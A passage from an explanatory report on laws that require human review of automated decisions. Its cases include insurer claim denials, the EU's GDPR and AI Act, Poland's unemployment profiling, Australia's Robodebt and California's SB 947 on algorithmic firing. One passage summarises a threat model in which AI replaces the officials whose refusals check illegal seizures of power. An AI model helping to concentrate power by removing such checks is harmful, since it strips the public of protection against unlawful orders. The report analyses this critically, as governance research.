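Utah's rule, which takes effect in January 2027, is stricter as written. But an insurer could say that each doctor independently agreed with the software, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. Indiana's rule is easier to check because opening a medical record leaves a trace on a computer. A reviewer must read the patient's record before an insurer downcodes a claim (pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed for) on the basis of AI alone. If Indiana applied the same rule to every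 refusal on medical grounds, an insurer could not run a system like PXDX, whose savings depended on not opening the files.

California comes closest to requiring a specialist, though a doctor could be competent in the relevant issues without being one. Much of its rule is older than SB 1120. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes how the plaintiffs suing Cigna rely on an earlier provision that requires a competent licensed physician to make such denials. If they are right, PXDX was already illegal in California. SB 1120 makes the duty more explicit, but someone still has to check whether doctors are performing it. Patients are badly placed to do so. Three of the six original plaintiffs lost their claims about PXDX because Cigna's evidence showed that the system had not reviewed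 their cases.

The Texas ban seems the strongest, but an insurer can dispute whether it applies. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". A list that matches tests to diagnoses is simpler than a language model, but most computer scientists would still call the matching an algorithm. A rule about what the doctor must read avoids this argument because it applies no matter what software marked the claim.

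State rules on review may also be little help to people in Medicare Advantage. The judge in the UnitedHealth case dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrode them.

### Why only refusals need a signature

These laws generally let software approve requests without a person. Insurers have a strong reason to find wrongful approvals, because they lose money on them. Wrongful refusals save insurers money but harm patients, most of whom don't appeal. Requiring human sign-off on refusals adds a check that insurers have little reason to provide themselves.

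Requiring a doctor's approval also makes refusing a small claim more expensive than paying it, as long as the doctor spends real time on the review. Suppose each review costs $200 and the doctor always agrees with the software. The insurer would still have no reason to refuse a $150 claim, so patients with small claims would benefit. But insurers would also pay for more useless tests, and some unnecessary treatment harms patients.

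The asymmetry may also make reviewers less alert. A medical director who sees only the cases that software has marked for refusal may get used to agreeing, especially if most of those refusals are correct. An insurer could counter this by mixing in some cases the software would have approved, without telling the director which they were, so that she would have to judge each case for herself.

Insurers can also get around the rule by delaying. If an insurer never answers a request, the patient goes without treatment and no doctor has to approve a denial. The California and Washington laws cover delays as well as refusals.

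### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required prior authorization before January 2026, when a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) introduced it for more than a dozen procedures in six states. Private companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, encouraged them to use AI. A human clinician must review every refusal.

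Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies earn a percentage of the savings. CMS reduces their pay if they score badly on quality, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But if patients appealed and won as often as they do in Medicare Advantage, a company would lose its payment on only about one refusal in ten. The clinician who is supposed to check the software would then work for a company that profits from most of its mistaken refusals.

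CMS soon warned four of the six companies about their performance. By February, Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it had agreed to make initial decisions within three days. CMS told Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington State, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance. CMS also threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer in Ohio, whose online portal was at least a month late. Genzeon and Zyter, the Arizona company, mostly blamed a rushed start, and Zyter said its technical problems had not affected clinical review.

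The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. An earlier release of about 1,000 pages showed widespread delays and refusals and included reports of patient harm, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Hanson cautions that the warning letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks.

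WISeR seems to reduce the use of the treatments it targets. In its first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the program did not change significantly. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett reported these results in the medical journal *JAMA* in October, as summarized in Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. CMS chose these services because it considered them prone to waste, so much of the decline may be good for patients and taxpayers. But some of it may come from doctors who stopped requesting treatments that particular patients needed. Human review of refusals can't protect those patients, because their doctors never submitted a request that could be refused.

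The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in May that WISeR effectively gives the companies authority over certain payment decisions. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

No figure comparable to Cigna's 1.2 seconds seems to have emerged from WISeR. CMS could require the companies to record how long each clinician has a patient's file open before signing a refusal. It could also ask independent doctors to decide a random sample of refused cases again, without telling them the original decision. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of wrongful refusals to within about five percentage points.

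## Benefit officials: European rules on human involvement

The European Union has one rule that covers automated decisions of almost every kind, including decisions about welfare benefits, whereas American states have written separate human review rules for insurers, courts and therapists. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, as stopping someone's unemployment benefit clearly does.

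Article 22 has three exceptions that let an organization fully automate a decision. The decision must be necessary for a contract, explicitly agreed to by the person, or authorized by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. The third exception matters most for benefits, because a parliament can use it to let software decide claims. Article 22 is therefore weaker than the "reserve of humanity" that some Spanish and Italian scholars defend. The limits on automation are tighter for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims depend on.

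Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives agencies another way to avoid it. Green (2021) warned that if a clerk clicks to confirm each result, the agency can argue that a human took part and that the article does not apply. The agency would then also avoid the article's related duties, such as giving people meaningful information about the system's logic. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, but their guidelines do not bind the courts.

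### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about loans. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ. She asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her. It told her the score and outlined the method, but cited trade secrecy to withhold the factors and their weights. It also said that it made no decisions, because its customers did.

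If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the score to OQ, because the lender had made the decision without knowing how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, had not made a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU closed this gap by ruling that the score itself is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

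Under the judgment, a human's actual influence on the decision matters more than their presence. The outcome also depends on evidence about how people use a score, because the court relied on a factual finding about the banks (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court set no threshold for how closely decisions must follow the score. A bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores presumably draws strongly on the scores, but one that refuses 70% might have a defense. The court's concern about a gap in protection also applies less when the same agency runs the software and makes the decision, because that agency can explain both.

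An agency might respond by telling its staff to change more results. If staff changed 5% of results at random, the agency would seem to depend less on its software but would probably make more mistakes.

The judgment also means that a national law authorizing automated benefit decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. A government can therefore automate claims if a person will intervene afterwards for those who ask. Few of the American patients who were refused coverage appealed, and people who have just lost their income may be no more likely to appeal.

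### Britain's test and the AI Act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The British statute therefore has roughly the same effect as the CJEU's interpretation.

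The British act also permits most fully automated decisions, provided that people are told about them and can contest them before a human. An agency whose reviewers only rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations can therefore usually continue if it offers these safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has long advised that reviewers should weigh information beyond the machine's recommendation and have the authority to override it. In 2026, it consulted on new guidance for automated decisions.

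Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds design requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them.

Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no others, although overseers may also have algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

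Awareness is a modest goal, because a clerk with 60 people to see in a day may know about automation bias and still have no time to look for errors. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty falls on the provider, while the bias arises in the office that uses the system, where managers set the caseload. That office must assign overseers with the necessary skills, but the duty doesn't require it to make them aware of the bias. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a clerk relied too much on the system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

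The European Parliament warned in an earlier opinion that people who work with AI lose opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills, but the act's final preamble leaves out this warning. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for benefits and the act's other listed uses.

### Poland's three profiles

Poland tried human sign-off on benefit decisions before most of these rules existed. From 2014, job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, or "profiles", that determined what help they could apply for. The software scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as age and disability, from existing records, and a counselor entered the other 16 during an interview. The counselor could then accept the profile or change it.

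| Profile | Intended for | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work soon | 2% | Job placement, and some other services if justified |
| II | People who needed help and seemed likely to benefit | 65% | The widest range, including training and subsidized jobs |
| III | People furthest from employment | 33% | No regular programs, and few special ones |

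The shares come from Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*. Special programs were supposed to help people in profile III, who often had a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction, but job centers rarely ran any. One counselor told researchers she was glad not to have to "take care of them".

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counselors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases. A later study put the figure below 4%. Changing a profile required a written justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

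They also had little time. The average counselor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and the average interview that December took 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counselors never asked some of the questions.

The unemployed could do little to correct mistakes. To prevent cheating, the ministry advised counselors to hide the list of possible answers, so people could not see which ones the counselor had ticked. Some did not know they had been profiled, and none could appeal. The ministry kept the scoring formula secret until 2016, when it lost a court case against the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group.

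The law called for help "appropriate" to each person's needs. But the ministry tuned the formula to place about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*. The formula was not designed to estimate anyone's chances of finding work. It also missed the ministry's targets, since about a third of people ended up in profile III.

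Poland's state auditors found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme on the narrower ground that only a statute, not a ministerial regulation, could specify which personal data the software used. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

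The SCHUFA judgment might have helped the Polish unemployed, but it came four years too late. Job centers accepted the profile more than 99% of the time, so a court could well have found that they drew strongly on it. Profiling would then have required a law that let people challenge the profile and obtain human intervention, and Poland offered neither. The AI Act might not have applied, because the software followed simple rules written by people, which the act generally does not count as AI.

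### Reading a low override rate

The Polish counselors changed 0.58% of profiles, or about 6 in every 1,000. Whether they were rubber-stamping depends on how many of the profiles were wrong. If 1% were wrong, the counselors could have corrected up to 58% of the errors, but if 20% were wrong, they corrected at most 3%.

Almost half of the counselors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew about the option and were willing to use it. If each counselor profiled 234 people once each, the average counselor would have made between one and two changes.

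More importantly, counselors could influence the result before the software calculated it. One question on the questionnaire was why a person found it hard to get work, and none of the 22 possible answers was homelessness. For a homeless client, one counselor might choose "too much competition" and another "health restrictions". A question about what people would do to find a job was just as open to interpretation. If someone would work abroad only for good enough pay, the counselor had to decide whether that counted as a yes.

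Some counselors used this freedom to get the profile they wanted. AlgorithmWatch found that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations. A counselor who does this has used her own judgment, but the software records that she accepted its result. Her influence could also be harmful, as some counselors made sure that homeless people were put in profile III whatever their score.

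Better data could distinguish these possibilities. The ministry could have asked a second counselor to interview a random sample of people again without knowing their profile. The software's logs could have shown whether counselors changed answers after seeing a result, and an unusual number of scores just past a cut-off would also have suggested that they did. To find out how much requiring a written justification discouraged changes, the ministry could have dropped the requirement in randomly chosen offices.

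Even then, someone would have had to define what made a profile wrong. This is hard when the formula was designed to produce fixed proportions and did not measure what people needed. A counselor could check whether the answers were accurate, but she had no clear standard for checking the profile itself.

### Overseers and a biased recommendation

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Like the judges with their risk scores, the professionals often overrode the software. The experiment covered hiring and lending, but benefit officials face a similar task when software recommends whom to help or investigate.

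The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. The participants added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan's proceeds to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI: a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and a "fair" AI that ignored both.

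Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair. The researchers randomly gave them the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI, and told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or returned more money.

The professionals did not follow the AI very often, and they followed the generic and fair versions equally often. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers therefore saw algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias they might have expected. The recommendations still affected the professionals' choices. Without AI, they tended to favor women and Germans, but with the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The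 fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The professionals rejected much of the advice, but not selectively enough to filter out the discrimination. Their own preferences for certain kinds of applicants also influenced their choices, to the same degree with or without AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from these results that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

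The experiment may be a little unfair to the overseers, because it paid them for picking high performers but not for fairness. The generic AI was also more accurate in the researchers' own checks, at about 91% compared with 85% for the fair AI, so a professional who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. Many may have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. But this is also true of real offices. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

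The contrast with Poland suggests the setting matters at least as much as human psychology. The professionals in the experiment could reject a recommendation with one click, while Polish counselors had to justify each change to a ministry that monitored them. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, also found that policy, organization, professional norms and technology all shaped how well staff could oversee the software.

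### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green thinks governments should stop relying on such rules as their main protection. The 41 policies he surveyed restrict fully automated decisions, protect officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm, or require human input to be meaningful. He doubts that people can do what these policies require, and he argues that the policies cause harm by making flawed systems look safe.

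A government that wants to use a dubious algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will make the final decision. The promise helps the algorithm gain acceptance without improving it, and when the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Poland's ministry presented profiling as advice that staff were free to reject, but its software showed them a warning that it was recording every rejection.

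Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

Critics can point to cases where oversight has worked. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* accepts much of Green's evidence but cites a promising 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova of a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a fault had caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could also see information about the family besides the score. Green could reply that agencies should have to produce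 this kind of evidence.

The In-Mind article recommends keeping human oversight, but defining its purpose and designing the job around that purpose, with suitable training and working conditions. Like Green, it warns that oversight can give false reassurance, because people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, whether or not the human improves anything.

Another problem with Green's proposal is that it tests the algorithm more strictly than the officials it would replace. Michigan's human reviewers, for example, also approved many false accusations of fraud. An agency that had to justify software but not its existing procedures might keep a bad human process for years. Public review can also miss the formula itself. Poland's parliament debated the profiling law after public consultation, but the ministry developed the formula separately and kept it secret. Under Green's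 proposal, the public would have needed to see the formula as well as the promise that a counselor could override it.

### Robodebt and the power to refuse

Australia removed the officials' checks. Its welfare agency had long checked people's reported income against tax records, and staff investigated any differences, sometimes by contacting employers, before demanding money back. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019, software did most of this work. If people could not provide old payslips, the agency divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights.

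Averaging could create false debts. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while claiming. But averaging her income over the year gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing, so she appeared to have failed to report A$13,000 and had to prove that she hadn't earned it in that period.

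The government stopped using averaged income alone in November 2019, after a legal challenge, and agreed in 2020 to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Robodebt is a partial test of an argument about AI and political power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders who want to seize power illegally have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse, delay or warn others. If AI did their work, a leader would need far fewer willing people. On this view, one human approver cannot replace the protection that a thousand officials provide, because a leader can pressure or dismiss one person much more easily.

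Having many officials makes it very likely that somebody will refuse an unlawful order, but the others may still carry it out. Suppose each official has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. A single approver will comply 95% of the time, while the chance that 100 officials all comply is only 0.6%. But on average 5% of the work goes undone in both cases. A refusal protects the public only if it persuades colleagues, reaches a court or becomes news. Officials are also not independent of each other, since most people look to their colleagues before they disobey.

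In Australia, people did object. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. Frontline staff complained, and from 2017 members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled against some of the debts. The scheme continued for more than two years after those rulings. The objectors could see the problem, but they lacked causal power, because the software could raise debts without their help. This supports the argument that automation removes a check, since under the old procedure an officer who found no evidence of a debt could have declined to raise it.

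Other parts of the Robodebt story weaken this argument. Senior officials had the legal advice and still went ahead, so having humans in those posts did not ensure a refusal. The old procedure also limited the damage mainly because it was slow. Staff had handled about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated scheme reached roughly that many a week. A slow procedure protects people from unlawful debts, but it also delays lawful payments. Finally, Robodebt was an unlawful policy of an elected government, not a coup, and officials might be more willing to refuse an order to arrest judges than an order to send letters about debts.

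A sign-off rule would probably have done little unless it limited how many cases each official could approve. One full-time official who approved 20,000 debts a week would have had about seven seconds for each. Role reservation would not have been enough either if the government could keep one human benefits officer and give the rest of the work to software. To preserve officials' ability to refuse as a check, a law would have to require enough officials to share the work and protect them from dismissal for refusing an unlawful order.

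Under such a law, an official with the discretion to block an unlawful debt could also use it to withhold a lawful benefit, as some Polish counselors did when they steered homeless people away from help. Claimants would still need a right to appeal officials' decisions.

The AI Act spreads authority this way for one use of AI, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The act has no similar rule for benefit decisions.

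## Managers: California's law on algorithmic dismissals

Cigna's doctors and Poland's job counselors could approve a machine's result without finding any evidence of their own. California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, was written to require independent evidence before an employer fires someone on a computer's advice. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, note that no other US state bans employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people.

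The best-known case is an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told federal labor regulators that its system tracked each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), the warehouse had about 2,500 full-time workers and fired roughly 300 for inefficiency in just over a year. Amazon denied that software fired anyone and said supervisors could override the system. Supervisors therefore already had a right to override, and the important questions are how often they used it and what they reviewed before deciding.

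### What the enacted law requires

SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to private employers and to state and local government. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), it covers software that turns data into a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, and that assists or replaces human discretion. It exempts databases and calculators.

The employer's duties depend on how much it relied on the software. It may not rely "solely" on the output to discipline or fire an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the output, it must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". If it relies on the output less than that, the act requires no review. The act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". The employment law firm Fisher Phillips complained about the same gap in an earlier bill in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. An employer could try to avoid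 the review by calling the output one factor among several. But if the state shows that the employer used software to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must demonstrate that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the employee, but could still act on other grounds. But the act doesn't specify how much time or training the reviewer must have. It also doesn't specify who she must be, so the employer could choose the supervisor who already wanted the employee dismissed.

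A dismissed employee receives a written notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the software used, but the act gives her no right to appeal.

The review requirement doesn't cover hiring, pay, schedules or the assignment of tasks. Unlike California's laws on school staff, SB 947 doesn't require managers to be human, so software could direct an employee's daily work until the company wanted to fire her. A companion law, SB 951, deals with mass layoffs, but the only requirement Xinhua reports is that employers add information about AI to the advance notices they already send.

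### How the word "independent" left the bill

Khan placed SB 947 among the bills that require a reviewer to bring evidence from outside the automated system. That description fit the earlier versions of the bill, which legislators weakened twice.

| | April 2026 | June 2026 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a human must review | Software assisted the decision | Employer relied primarily on software | Employer relied primarily on software |
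| What the reviewer must do | Investigate independently and compile supporting information | Investigate independently | Corroborate, using the software's own data or other relevant information |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, termination, deactivation | Discipline, termination, deactivation | Discipline, termination |

The April wording comes from a legislative analysis titled *SB 947*, and the June wording from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). "Deactivation" means cutting someone off from an app that gives them work. The June version also covered independent contractors, but the final version refers only to employees. It therefore appears to leave out many drivers for Uber and Lyft, which both opposed the bill. In *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney promised "independent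 verification", but when the legislature passed the bill, the office promised only "verification".

The enacted text lists evidence that a reviewer may use, including managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. But the reviewer may instead use data "collected or used to produce the ADS output", where ADS means automated decision system. A reviewer could therefore comply by checking the software's conclusion only against the software's own records.

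A person can sometimes catch a system's mistake by reviewing only the system's own data. The Assembly committee describes a company whose AI cameras penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. Anyone who watched the footage could have seen the mistake, because the footage contained more information than the score and a human could interpret it better.

The method fails when the data are wrong or leave out what matters. Suppose software recommends firing warehouse workers whose scanners sit idle, and 75% of its recommendations are justified. A log of an idle scanner looks the same whether the worker was resting or the scanner was broken, so a manager who rereads it should still be 75% confident. Suppose the manager also asks a coworker, who would report idleness in 80% of the cases where the worker was idle and in 10% of the cases where the worker wasn't. The odds that the dismissal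 is justified start at 3 to 1. If the coworker reports idleness, the odds rise by a factor of 0.8/0.1, or 8, to 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the coworker says the worker wasn't idle, the odds change by a factor of 0.2/0.9, to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%.

Evidence is independent in this sense if it could have contradicted the score. Several items on the act's list might not qualify. A supervisor may have written an evaluation while looking at the same productivity dashboard, and a personnel file may contain warnings the software generated. Customer reviews may already be part of the score.

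### SB 7 and the argument over cost

McNerney's previous attempt, SB 7, had a similar rule on human review. It would also have required employers to tell workers and job applicants in advance about the systems they used, and restricted the use of customer ratings. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that applied even to innocuous tools, and argued that customer ratings could help employers reward good workers. He also thought that forthcoming privacy rules would partly address the problem, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025).

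None of those objections concerned human review. SB 947 dropped the advance notices and the restriction on ratings, and Newsom signed it the following year. The Assembly had passed it 53 to 14, so it was much more contentious than the school staffing laws.

The unions and their allies argued that software was already firing people. In their letter to the Assembly committee, they cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those, or 12% of all the managers, said they let it make final decisions without human input. These figures are self-reported and cover more than dismissals. The unions and their allies also mentioned Amazon warehouses where speed quotas led workers to skip bathroom breaks. SB 947 does little about this problem, since an employer may still set the quota and a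 reviewer may confirm that a worker missed it.

Lorena Gonzalez, who heads the California Federation of Labor Unions, made a different argument for SB 7, telling BenefitsPRO (2025) that "Bosses should have souls". This is the strong argument from dignity, that a person losing her livelihood is owed a decision by another person. SB 947 meets that demand only minimally, because the reviewer doesn't have to meet the employee or hear her side before the company dismisses her.

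A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill covered businesses of every size and even low-risk software, and that any misstep would lead to costly litigation. The legislature had already dropped a provision that let workers sue, and only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the final version, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, still told the Guardian that the new workplace laws "have teeth" and impose too many requirements on each tool.

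The coalition's best argument was that the bill might discourage software that reduces bias. Employers in California can generally fire people without giving a reason, and SB 947 doesn't require corroboration when a manager acts on a hunch. To avoid paperwork, a company could stop using a consistent score and let supervisors decide alone. That could make some dismissals less fair, since advice from the "fair" AI removed the professionals' gender bias in the European Commission's hiring experiment. Requiring evidence for every dismissal, whether a person or software proposed it, would avoid the problem but cost much more.

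### What people do after they see a recommendation

SB 947 lets a manager see the software's recommendation before looking for evidence. A field experiment at MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, suggests how much that can matter. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 real entries in a health equity competition, for a total of 3,002 decisions. They randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: working alone, seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, or seeing that recommendation with a written rationale.

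Screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendations, according to the abstract reproduced by Ethical Psychology (2025). The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection, the closest equivalent to recommending dismissal.

An earlier account of the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), separates factual criteria from matters of opinion. The AI's written rationales did not significantly change how screeners applied factual criteria, but on matters of opinion, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. The 72 experts were as susceptible as the 156 community screeners. If the same holds in offices, an AI's rationale may sway a manager less on whether an employee missed three shifts than on whether the employee has a poor attitude.

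More agreement with the AI doesn't necessarily mean worse judgment. Experts' later in-depth evaluations of the entries indicated that both groups with AI had made better decisions than the people who screened alone. The rationales increased compliance without improving decisions over the bare recommendations, and they may have led screeners to reject some promising entries. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports a less favorable result from a later version of the study, in which only the bare recommendations improved on human screening. The rationales again increased compliance without improving accuracy.

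Explanations about fairness may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole in which such explanations made the joint human-AI decisions fairer. The researchers simulated the AI and its explanations to control the bias, and they acknowledge that a real AI might be more persuasive.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington tested how biased AI advice affects hiring choices. Without AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, they chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026). The European professionals often rejected the AI's advice, so deference varies with the setting, but participants in both experiments took on some of the AI's bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes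 another experiment in which people shown a score moved their judgments towards it without becoming more accurate, and racial disparities widened in some conditions.

These results fit the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that involved making decisions, such as judging whether a review is fake, and did relatively better when creating content. The meta-analysis is now partly out of date because the AI systems in its studies were much weaker than current ones. The MIT Solve experiment doesn't overturn it, since outperforming unaided screeners is easier than outperforming both the screeners and the AI.

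Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI becomes more reliable, employers will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. For example, suppose a proper check takes $50 worth of a manager's effort and always finds any error. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a bonus of $500 per error found would cover her effort. If 1% are wrong, the bonus would have to be $5,000.

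### One dismissal, reviewed twice

Suppose warehouse software recommends firing Rosa, a picker whose scanner was idle for 11 hours in May. If the company relies primarily on the recommendation, it needs a human to corroborate the recommendation.

Lee, the first manager, collects evidence before he opens the software's report. He knows only that the case concerns Rosa's pace in May. He checks the shift roster, speaks to her supervisor and asks Rosa about the month. He learns that she spent six shifts training new employees, which involves little scanning, and writes down that he sees no grounds for dismissal. Then he opens the report and finds that nearly all the idle time fell on those six shifts. He concludes that the output is misleading, and the company may not use it to fire her. The review takes him three hours.

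Now suppose the case goes to Grant, who reads the recommendation first and then looks for evidence to support it. The scanner log shows the same 11 hours. Rosa's personnel file contains two warnings about idle time, and her supervisor called her slow in her last evaluation. Grant records that three sources corroborate the software, and he finishes in 15 minutes. But all three sources rely on the same scanner, since the software generated both warnings from scanner data and the supervisor wrote the evaluation with the dashboard open.

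He need not be lazy or want Rosa gone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged answers while seeing the output of an AI they knew was usually but not always correct. It found that helping them effectively was difficult. Rosa's file looks convincing to someone who already expects her to be slow, and nothing in it would prompt Grant to check the roster.

Rosa receives her notice and asks what data the software used. She can then tell the company about the training shifts, but it doesn't have to reopen the case. If she complains to the Labor Commissioner, the company can produce the log, the warnings and the evaluation. These records would probably satisfy the enacted text, which allows the log alone to serve as corroboration. Under the June version, the commissioner could have asked what Grant had investigated independently.

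Lee's method has risks too. Coworkers may cover for a friend, and a persuasive employee may talk a manager out of a justified dismissal. In the error-rate formula, looking for outside evidence should raise the share of errors caught, but it could also raise the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

### Making managers review for themselves

Employers can make managers more likely to behave like Lee, most directly by having them record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This is a form of what Buçinca and colleagues (2021) call cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts their finding that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but that users liked it less than easier designs. A company that chooses software by asking managers which version they prefer may therefore choose the one that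 makes them least careful.

Forming a view before seeing the software's assessment is harder in a dismissal than in a laboratory, because the manager already knows that something has drawn attention to the employee. Employers could mix the flagged employee's file with those of employees the software had not flagged, but managers would then be searching innocent people's records. It is less intrusive to hide only the score and the reasons until the manager has written down a view.

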